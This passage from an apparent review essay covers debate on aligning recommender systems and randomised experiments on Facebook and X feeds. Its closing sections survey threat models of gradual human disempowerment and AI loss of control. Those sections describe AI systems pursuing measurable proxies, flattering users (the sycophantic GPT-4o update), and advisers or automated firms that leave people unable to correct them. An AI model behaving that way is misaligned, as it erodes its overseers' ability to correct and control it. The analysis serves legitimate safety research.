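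Shah's second objection accepts that any change to a feed would affect a vast number of people. But he argued that unless the change fixes a known problem, nobody can be confident it will do more good than harm. Suppose a change has a 52% chance of making a billion people's evenings slightly better and a 48% chance of making them slightly worse by the same amount. Its expected value is 4% of what it would be if the improvement were certain. With a billion users that might still be a lot, but someone would have to know the odds were 52 to 48 rather than the reverse.

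He also thought that anyone whose real aim was to make advanced AI safe should do whatever work helps most with that, and he expected it would not be work on recommenders. The two kinds of work need much the same skills, so few people would be suited only to working on recommenders.

Vendrov conceded the first point, and a note added to the post in October 2021 described the evidence of concrete harm as weak and speculative. He answered the second in *All of IvanVendrov's Comments + Replies*, arguing that some changes would be good in most circumstances, whether or not recommenders were doing damage. For example, feeds could optimise for what people approve of after reflection, let people say what they want in ordinary language, or open their workings to researchers.

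Shah described how each could go wrong. People might, on reflection, cut out all the fun they consider unworthy, then find the app so dull that they stop using it. If the feed took requests, they might ask for proof that their political opponents are terrible and never ask for anything on the other side. Researchers with access to the system would find some kind of bias, as they would in any algorithm, and the bad publicity might force the company to switch it off. The last is rather far-fetched, but well-meant interventions do sometimes backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a real campaign for a social good that backfired because the recommender learned from users' responses and made the platform more engaging.

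Shah also asked why outsiders should expect to do better than the companies' own staff, unless they could point to a gap between what is profitable and what is good for users. A feed funded by advertising has such a gap in principle, because an hour that a user regrets earns as much as one they enjoyed. Vendrov and Nixon did not have the evidence to show how large the gap is in practice.

Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about whether recommenders are the right kind of system to learn from. Shah saw alignment as mainly about systems that deliberately plan in unfamiliar situations. Vendrov replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought most such systems merely repeat what has worked in the past, and YouTube's small ranking model fits Shah's description better than Vendrov's.

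Shah's advice to work on advanced AI directly has become more persuasive since 2019. At that time, recommenders were unusual in having feedback from huge numbers of people and a steady stream of attackers. Chatbots with a billion users now have both, and they also have to understand requests in ordinary language, a problem Vendrov and Nixon had hoped to study through recommenders. People who care mostly about advanced AI therefore have less reason to work on recommenders than they did. The direct benefit to users is a better reason, if someone can show that it exists.

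### How anyone would measure alignment

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender read Vendrov and Nixon's post and asked what it would mean for a recommender to be aligned. Netflix's was already aligned in the basic sense that people would certainly prefer its recommendations to random ones, but without a measurement, the engineer could not tell whether any change was progress. Another reader proposed a minimum standard, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. This reader had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations and was not sure that YouTube met the standard.

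The engineer's later replies show why the question is hard. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and few of them rate anything. If Netflix followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether they had really wanted Netflix. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so in theory it does well only if people think it is worth paying for. That defence doesn't apply to a free feed. The question is especially awkward for Vendrov and Nixon because their 1% is a difference in the quantity that the engineer did not know how to measure.

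Companies have mostly avoided the general question by working on particular complaints. *What are you optimizing for?*, by Vendrov, Nixon and others, describes several examples. Early feeds that maximised clicks rewarded misleading headlines, so Yahoo and Facebook began to measure how long people stayed on a page before returning to the feed. Later, companies trained models to recognise clickbait using examples labelled by people, which worked better. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for wellbeing, but by 2021 it had published no evidence of the effect on users. Fixing one problem can also create another. For example, moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

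The paper's own proposals are ways to find out what people value before something goes wrong. Companies could borrow the wellbeing surveys that governments use. They could also show users a summary of their past month's viewing and ask how happy they are with it, which would capture a more considered judgement than a click. And they could learn from users continuously, through interfaces that let users state and correct what they want.

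Another proposal is to involve everyone affected in the design. A volunteer food delivery service has tried this with the algorithm that matches donations to recipients. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. For each decision, the models ranked the options, and the option with the most points across all the rankings won. The new system distributed food more fairly, and the people involved also thought it was fairer. This is a much easier case than a feed with a billion users who disagree about politics, because the service has only a few groups of people and they share a purpose.

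### Influence on language models

Ideas seem to have moved mainly from general AI alignment to recommenders. *What are you optimizing for?* draws on alignment research for its methods. Jan Leike helped develop the technique of training AI on human preferences in 2017, three years before he and Krueger published their work on recommenders. But that later paper also contains a warning that applies to language models, which is that any system trained on human feedback can score better by changing what people want.

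The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a related failure, in which users' ratings played the role that clicks play in feeds. The problem with optimising for immediate reactions had been familiar from feeds for years, but OpenAI missed it. Some later alignment research draws on the recommender literature. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, cites *What are you optimizing for?* and two related articles. These citations show that researchers are reading this work, but not that it has changed how any company trains a language model.

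Language models may improve recommender systems more than work on recommender systems has improved language models. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that people could tell about their long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and that would adjust its suggestions to match. This was difficult to build in 2019. It should be much easier now that companies are putting language models into their recommenders, although companies that earn money from viewing time have little reason to suggest activities that would reduce it.

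## What experiments on social media feeds found

Since Rohin Shah questioned the evidence against recommenders in 2019, researchers have run large experiments on real feeds. Usually they change the feed for a randomly chosen group, leave it unchanged for everyone else, and survey both groups afterwards. Because the assignment is random, if the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the feed caused the difference.

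Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 55% of it, and an effect of 0.03 SD would move them above about 51%. Many of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters. A common method is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

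### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta's researchers and outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users got a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, for three months. Those users spent far less time on both platforms, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. The chronological feed did not significantly change polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

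Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers cause polarisation. For three months, they reduced the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users from 54% to 36%. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. One reason may be that politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

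Other experiments in the series had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. In July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of content from those sources.

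"No effect" here means no effect large enough to detect. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham puts the effects of three of the feed changes on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations (SD). Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 SD in 40 years, so 0.03 SD is roughly one year's growth.

### Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed Facebook's ordinary feed while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from early November.

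Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length had 59. If the emergency changes had lowered that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would have been 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because the drop began when the experiment was almost half over. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

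The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the results on attitudes. For about half of the experiment, the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, which might affect people's politics less than the usual one. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, a standard safeguard against adjusting an analysis to suit the results. Meta had no obligation to do the same, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

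Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Later teams have mostly worked without the platforms' help.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did not need X's help because the platform lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and the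 effect of switching it off for people who had.

| Effect, in SD | Switching on (1,206 people started without the algorithm) | Switching off (3,759 people started with it) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, overall | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
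| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from the last row, switching the algorithmic feed on had a statistically significant effect on every measure, and switching it off had none. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. People changed their views on issues in the news, but they did not change their party or come to dislike the other party more.

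To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from both feeds for several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

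The estimated effect of switching on X's default feed comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen to avoid it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. These people were slightly older and better educated than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers cannot rule out differences in personality. For example, people who want control over their feed might react more strongly to losing it. The shift also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely affected, but the sample was too small to be sure.

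### How the asymmetry changes the earlier results

Most Facebook users in the 2020 study had presumably spent years with the algorithm before Guess and colleagues switched it off. If it had influenced which pages and groups they joined, the chronological feed would still have been full of posts from those pages and groups. One would expect a null result if the algorithm had never affected anyone's politics, but also if it had done so years earlier and the effect had lasted. The experiment does suggest that switching the algorithm off for three months is not a remedy.

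The other null results are harder to explain this way. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, even those users had chosen to follow, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut most of the exposure to untrustworthy sources. If the algorithm's influence persisted through followed accounts, showing fewer of their posts should have had some effect. Opinions may outlast the posts that formed them, or Facebook's algorithm may have had little political effect in the first place. Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them. They reduced it because increasing it seemed less ethical.

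There is separate evidence that whom people follow can affect their politics. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. The political effects were larger than those of traditional campaign outreach. But some participants earned money from quizzes about the videos, so they probably watched more closely than an ordinary follower would.

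*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments that gave people more slanted video recommendations on gun policy or the minimum wage. Their attitudes changed little, but the exposure was brief and would have given them little time to build up a new set of accounts to follow.

### What engagement ranking promotes

Researchers have also checked whether people want the posts that engagement ranking promotes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the first ten posts in their algorithmic feed and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The algorithmic posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24 SD) than the chronological ones, and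 they left readers feeling worse about that side. Users liked the algorithmic posts slightly better overall, but they liked the political ones less than those in the chronological feed.

Ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted reduced both the anger and the hostility. But the hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed ranked this way might therefore be calmer but more one-sided.

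*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that X promoted to 715 Americans with the values those people said they held, such as caring for others or respect for tradition. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly to conflict with them (−0.15). Replies may be part of the reason, because they count heavily in X's formula and people often reply to posts they disagree with.

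Both studies measured what a feed contained at one moment and how people reacted to it. They give good reason to think engagement is a poor guide to what people want, but they don't show lasting changes in anyone's attitudes.

### Changing the ranking

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile posts up or down people's feeds to test whether seeing more or fewer of them changes attitudes. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and support for political violence, and the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of them. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, including three days of baseline measurements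 at the start.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the milder feed, but not in the survey afterwards. There was no significant effect on how much they used X.

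Piccardi and colleagues' result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's own algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of hostile posts from the milder feed, a much more targeted change than switching between X's two feeds. They showed that a ranking algorithm can affect how people feel about the other party, but they did not test whether X's algorithm has made people more hostile.

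*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that challenged political stereotypes, a fourth favoured political posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth added news from reliable sources.

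On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5-point change to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation. By Cunningham's figures, the change in the broader index would reverse only about one year of it.

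Participants spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. The increase on X suggests that a company can make its feed less polarising without users spending less time on it. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. There was no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

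The evidence that the rankings reduced polarisation is not very strong. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result passed only the usual 5% test for significance. If the ten outcomes were independent and the rankings had no effect, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would pass. All five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, which gives the result some support, but they shared a control group. If that group happened to be unusually polarised, all five rankings could have looked effective. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment makes a real effect more plausible.

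### Hiding toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic content from people's social media feeds made them more anxious and depressed. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that at least a third of readers would be expected to call toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

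Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so the loss of toxic posts was probably the cause. People whose feeds hid toxic posts also reported more loneliness. The effect was larger for those who saw more posts from ordinary people than from celebrities and organisations, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter cut people off from arguments among people they cared about.

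One experiment on 664 people is not enough to conclude that abuse is good for readers. Another 730 people enrolled but were excluded because they did not complete the later survey or did not use the extension enough, although they were no more likely than the rest to have had the filter. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings on many more participants, including one that moved toxic posts down without hiding them, and found that the five taken together had no effect on well-being. Still, the smaller experiment supports Shah's warning that a change to a feed can easily do harm when nobody knows how the feed affects people.

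### What randomising individuals leaves out

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone would also change what other people post. A simple model separates the two effects:

change in a person's attitudes = a × F + b × S

Here F is 1 if the person's own feed changes and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the share of all users whose feeds change. In an experiment, S is practically zero for both groups, so the difference between the groups is a. If the platform changes everyone's feed, F and S are both 1 and the effect is a + b. Even a large experiment cannot measure b unless its participants are a noticeable share of the platform's users.

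An important reason to expect b to be large is that creators adapt to the algorithm. If angry posts get the most readers, politicians and journalists have a reason to write them, and people with chronological feeds see them too, so a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without the algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect that rewarding constructive posts across a whole platform would change what creators write, and that less polarised users would share less polarising material. If a is −0.03 SD and b is −0.10 SD, the full effect would be −0.13 SD, more than four times the experimental result.

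The two effects can also have opposite signs. In the Warwick experiment, part of the harm to mental health from hiding toxic posts may have come from missing arguments that everyone else could still see. If everyone had the filter, there would be less to miss, and people might argue more politely or talk about something else. The harm could then shrink or disappear.

The effects can spread to people who don't use the platform. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that about 21% of American adults use X, but they include many journalists and politicians. What they see there can influence newspapers and parliamentary debates.

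Cunningham, who has worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, tried to estimate how much the 2020 experiments missed. The experiments changed only part of a person's feed, had typically run for about six weeks when participants were surveyed, and did not change the feeds of that person's friends and family. He guesses that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Multiplying an effect of 0.03 standard deviations by 20 would give 0.6, more than half of the growth in American polarisation over 40 years. But he doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later growth was among people who were not online, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

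A platform could estimate b by changing the feed for whole towns or countries at a time and comparing them with places where the feed stayed the same. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a study that made a similar comparison using Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That estimate includes effects on students whose friends had joined, but it measures the effect of access to an early version of Facebook, not the effect of how a modern feed ranks posts.

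The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a plan by some of the team to offer alternative feeds to users of Bluesky, a smaller social network. If enough people chose them, creators might adapt. But people who choose a gentler feed probably differ from those who don't, so it would be harder to tell what effect the feed had.

### Small effects on a billion people

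Suppose a billion people use a feed, their hostility to the other party follows a bell curve, and the most hostile 1%, or 10 million people, count as extremely hostile. If the feed made everyone 0.03 standard deviations more hostile, about 800,000 more people would reach that level of hostility. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would add about 3.7 million. Real effects are unlikely to be the same for everyone, and the numbers would be lower if the effects were smallest among people already close to that level.

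Under the expected-harm formula, such an effect would give feeds high priority if the change is harmful and researchers have some idea how to prevent it. The results from Stray and colleagues come close to meeting both conditions for polarisation. Their better rankings reduced it by about 0.04 standard deviations, and a platform could apply them to everyone at little cost. The main doubts are whether the effect is real and whether slightly less hostility is worth a slightly worse experience for users.

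Gauthier and colleagues found a shift four times as large as 0.03 SD, but it is harder to classify as a harm. A conservative may welcome it, and a progressive would presumably be less troubled by a shift the other way. People on both sides have reason to worry that a company can change opinions on a war by changing a ranking formula, whether or not it intends to. That worry depends on reach, since the same formula on a network of a thousand people would have no political importance.

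Effects too small for these experiments to detect can also decide elections. Nyhan and colleagues designed their study to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one point each. A feed that shifted half a point of the vote from Biden to Trump could have reversed all three results, because it would have changed each margin by a full point. The study would probably not have detected a shift that small.

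The loss of well-being that Vendrov and Nixon assumed is smaller still. If someone spends two hours a day on feeds and that time is 1% worse than it could be, they lose about 0.08% of the value of their day. That might be 0.008 points on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, or about 0.004 SD if people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. By Vendrov and Nixon's estimate, a loss of this size across all users adds up to a million years of healthy life every year. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found a significant effect on well-being, but their experiments were far too small to detect an effect this small.

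An effect too small to detect could therefore be large enough to justify priority, but nobody would know whether it was harmful or beneficial. A simple experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.004 SD would need about 2 million people to answer a survey, though adjusting for their earlier answers would reduce that number. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, so Meta could run such an experiment on less than 1% of them.

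## Wide adoption as a route to losing human control

People corrected several of the failures described so far. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within a week, and Michigan switched off its automatic fraud decisions after almost two years. Some researchers worry that companies and governments could come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody could make such corrections, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. If they are right, integration is part of the control problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it that way, although the researchers who developed this concern mostly write about humans becoming "disempowered".

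### Christiano on getting what people can measure

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error helps much less when the goal is for Bob to work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal.

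Institutions would then use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, much as social media feeds pursue engagement. Police forces would try to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and might hide their failures and intimidate anyone who complained. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulated them into believing their money was having an effect on the world. For a while people could notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to follow, and they would need AI to repair it, but that AI would also pursue something measurable. Many people would be getting richer, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed their adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

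None of this requires an AI that wants power. Christiano adds such systems only in the second part of the essay.

### Critch on processes that nobody drives

If institutions drift in this way, fixing or removing any one of them may not help. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch compares the problem to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

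His main example is a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and those that automate less fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries begin to trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else. They sell people cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on them too much to shut them down. In other versions, companies automate engineering before management, or banks automate themselves to keep up, but competition to produce more still leads to the same ending.

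Aligning one company's software would not end that competition, so Critch thinks society also has to reduce it. But a company whose AI really served its shareholders could also automate fully, trade with the others and produce just as efficiently, and it would have no reason to let its owners run out of water. The story therefore depends on how much serving people well slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size. If the less careful one grows by 10% a year and the more careful one by 8%, the careful company still makes up 37% of their combined size after 30 years. If the rates are 30% and 10%, it makes up less than 1%. Critch does not estimate which case is closer to the truth.

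### Kasirzadeh on decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The decisive hypothesis is that the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the resources people need to live. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

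Her scenario for 2040 combines harms that people usually discuss separately. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each harm can make the others worse. For example, a government that nobody believes would struggle to organise a response to a long blackout. An inspector who examined one AI system at a time might rate each a moderate risk and miss their combined danger.

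### The premises of gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario leads to a collapse that everyone would notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that could happen while the economy booms. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour, thinking and consent.
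2. AI will remove much of that need by doing the same work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that hand more over to AI, so those that hold back lose ground.
4. As people lose influence over one institution, the others become less able to restore it.

If all four are true, people could end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They might still live comfortably on a share of the growing economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they could no longer afford to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

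People easily overlook how much influence they get from being needed, because every society so far has needed them. Voters and shoppers steer governments and companies on purpose, but shoppers have money mainly because someone pays them to work. Culture has depended on people too, since a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. AI writers could keep spreading a movement's ideas after it has no followers left.

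### A state that no longer depends on wages

Taxation shows how the premises combine. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers from them. Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, €70 billion of it from taxes on wages. It spends €1 billion a year on technical colleges, which raise wages by €5 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, that brings in €1.5 billion in tax. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work, and the same colleges raise wages by only €0.5 billion.

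| | People do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | €100 billion | €200 billion |
| Revenue from taxes on wages | €70 billion | €10 billion |
| Government's yearly gain or loss on the colleges | +€0.5 billion | −€0.85 billion |
| Wage taxes lost if half of all workers strike for a month | 2.9% of revenue | 0.2% of revenue |

The government is twice as rich and could easily afford the colleges. But it no longer has a financial reason to want them, and workers have lost most of their power to demand them.

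Competition would push governments further toward replacing people with AI. If rival states let AI run their armies and plan their economies, a state that kept people in those jobs might become weaker. Automating the police and army would also remove people who can refuse orders, and the possibility of refusal has always limited what rulers can do. Better surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grew.

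Voters might respond by demanding that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic fix relies on the state staying responsive to citizens when it has less reason to.

Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to tax its citizens. Such states can become less accountable to their people. Norway is an important exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes wages and needs people to staff its army and hospitals, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state needs its citizens for almost nothing.

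### Pensioners and past automation

Retired people are evidence against the claim that institutions serve people because they need their labor. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions, evidently because retired people vote. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has argued that old people nevertheless lose most of their influence long before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the people who shape culture and hold power. That may be true, but it suggests a milder outcome, in which people lose influence but keep their incomes. Pensioners also benefit from living among workers who expect to retire one day, and a fully automated society would have few such workers.

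Another objection is that two centuries of automation did not end popular control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. But AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that automation creates. Rising wages would not mean that labour will keep its value, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it has taken over the last ones.

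### Whether owners would keep control

Researcher Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the most detailed objections. He argues that if AI earns no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if it does earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. He also argues that competition gives owners a reason to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but no reason to let it keep the profits. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people and does not see why that group would lose power too.

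Kulveit answered that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that people can nominally receive income without controlling it. For example, Britain's tax office descends from bodies that collected customs for the king around the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say over spending the money, and now has almost none. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. This is a good objection to the example, because the argument needs cases where powerful people lost control without a fight.

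Even if Davidson is right, most people have little reason to feel reassured. Someone with no savings, no job and no influence over the government is in much the same position whether a few billionaires or a network of AI systems makes the decisions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point with a formal model. If AI remains a tool, how everyone else fares depends on how much the people who control it care about them. If AI has its own goals and the law protects people from it, that protection lasts only if the cost it imposes on the AI stays large relative to what the AI can produce.

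### Whether aligned AI would warn people

Davidson also thinks leaders with truthful, very capable AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and would agree to stop. Only a few governments and companies would need to cooperate. He can imagine everyone losing power even after researchers have solved alignment, but he guesses this is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

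Kulveit expects a government's AI adviser to be loyal to the government as an institution, in which case officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it were loyal to the president instead, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that they might see it and go ahead anyway, accepting their AI's eventual takeover in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power. Another asked why today's leaders so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available.

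An AI can also do harm when it can only give advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how a person can gradually lose power when an AI that only answers questions is optimising for something else. When Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view, he imagined a market in which people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling truthful AI. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that such a preference is realistic. Companies seem less likely to stop selling truthful AI, since people need accurate answers for much of their work, and Davidson expects that some companies would at least keep truthful models for themselves.

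### Whether people could still reverse course

A gradual process should give people time to react. Davidson argues that most of the work can wait, because once the problem has begun researchers will understand it much better and have better AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that drift into catastrophe as each change reinforces the next, with hardly any organised opposition. He expects AI to provoke political movements and perhaps serious conflict, partly because people will act on what they think is coming. These reactions could slow the process, reverse it or make it more violent.

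Opposition seems likely, but it may work only if it comes early. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People could not easily roll that back, he said, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI could stop them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, accepts the danger and knows of no good proposed solution.

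How long people have before they lose control therefore depends on how fast they delegate work compared with how fast they can take it back. After Michigan switched off MiDAS's fraud decisions, it needed eleven years to replace the rest of the system. A state that automated its tax office, courts and police within five years might have no trained staff left by the time anyone finished investigating the first serious failure.

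### Attempts to measure the process

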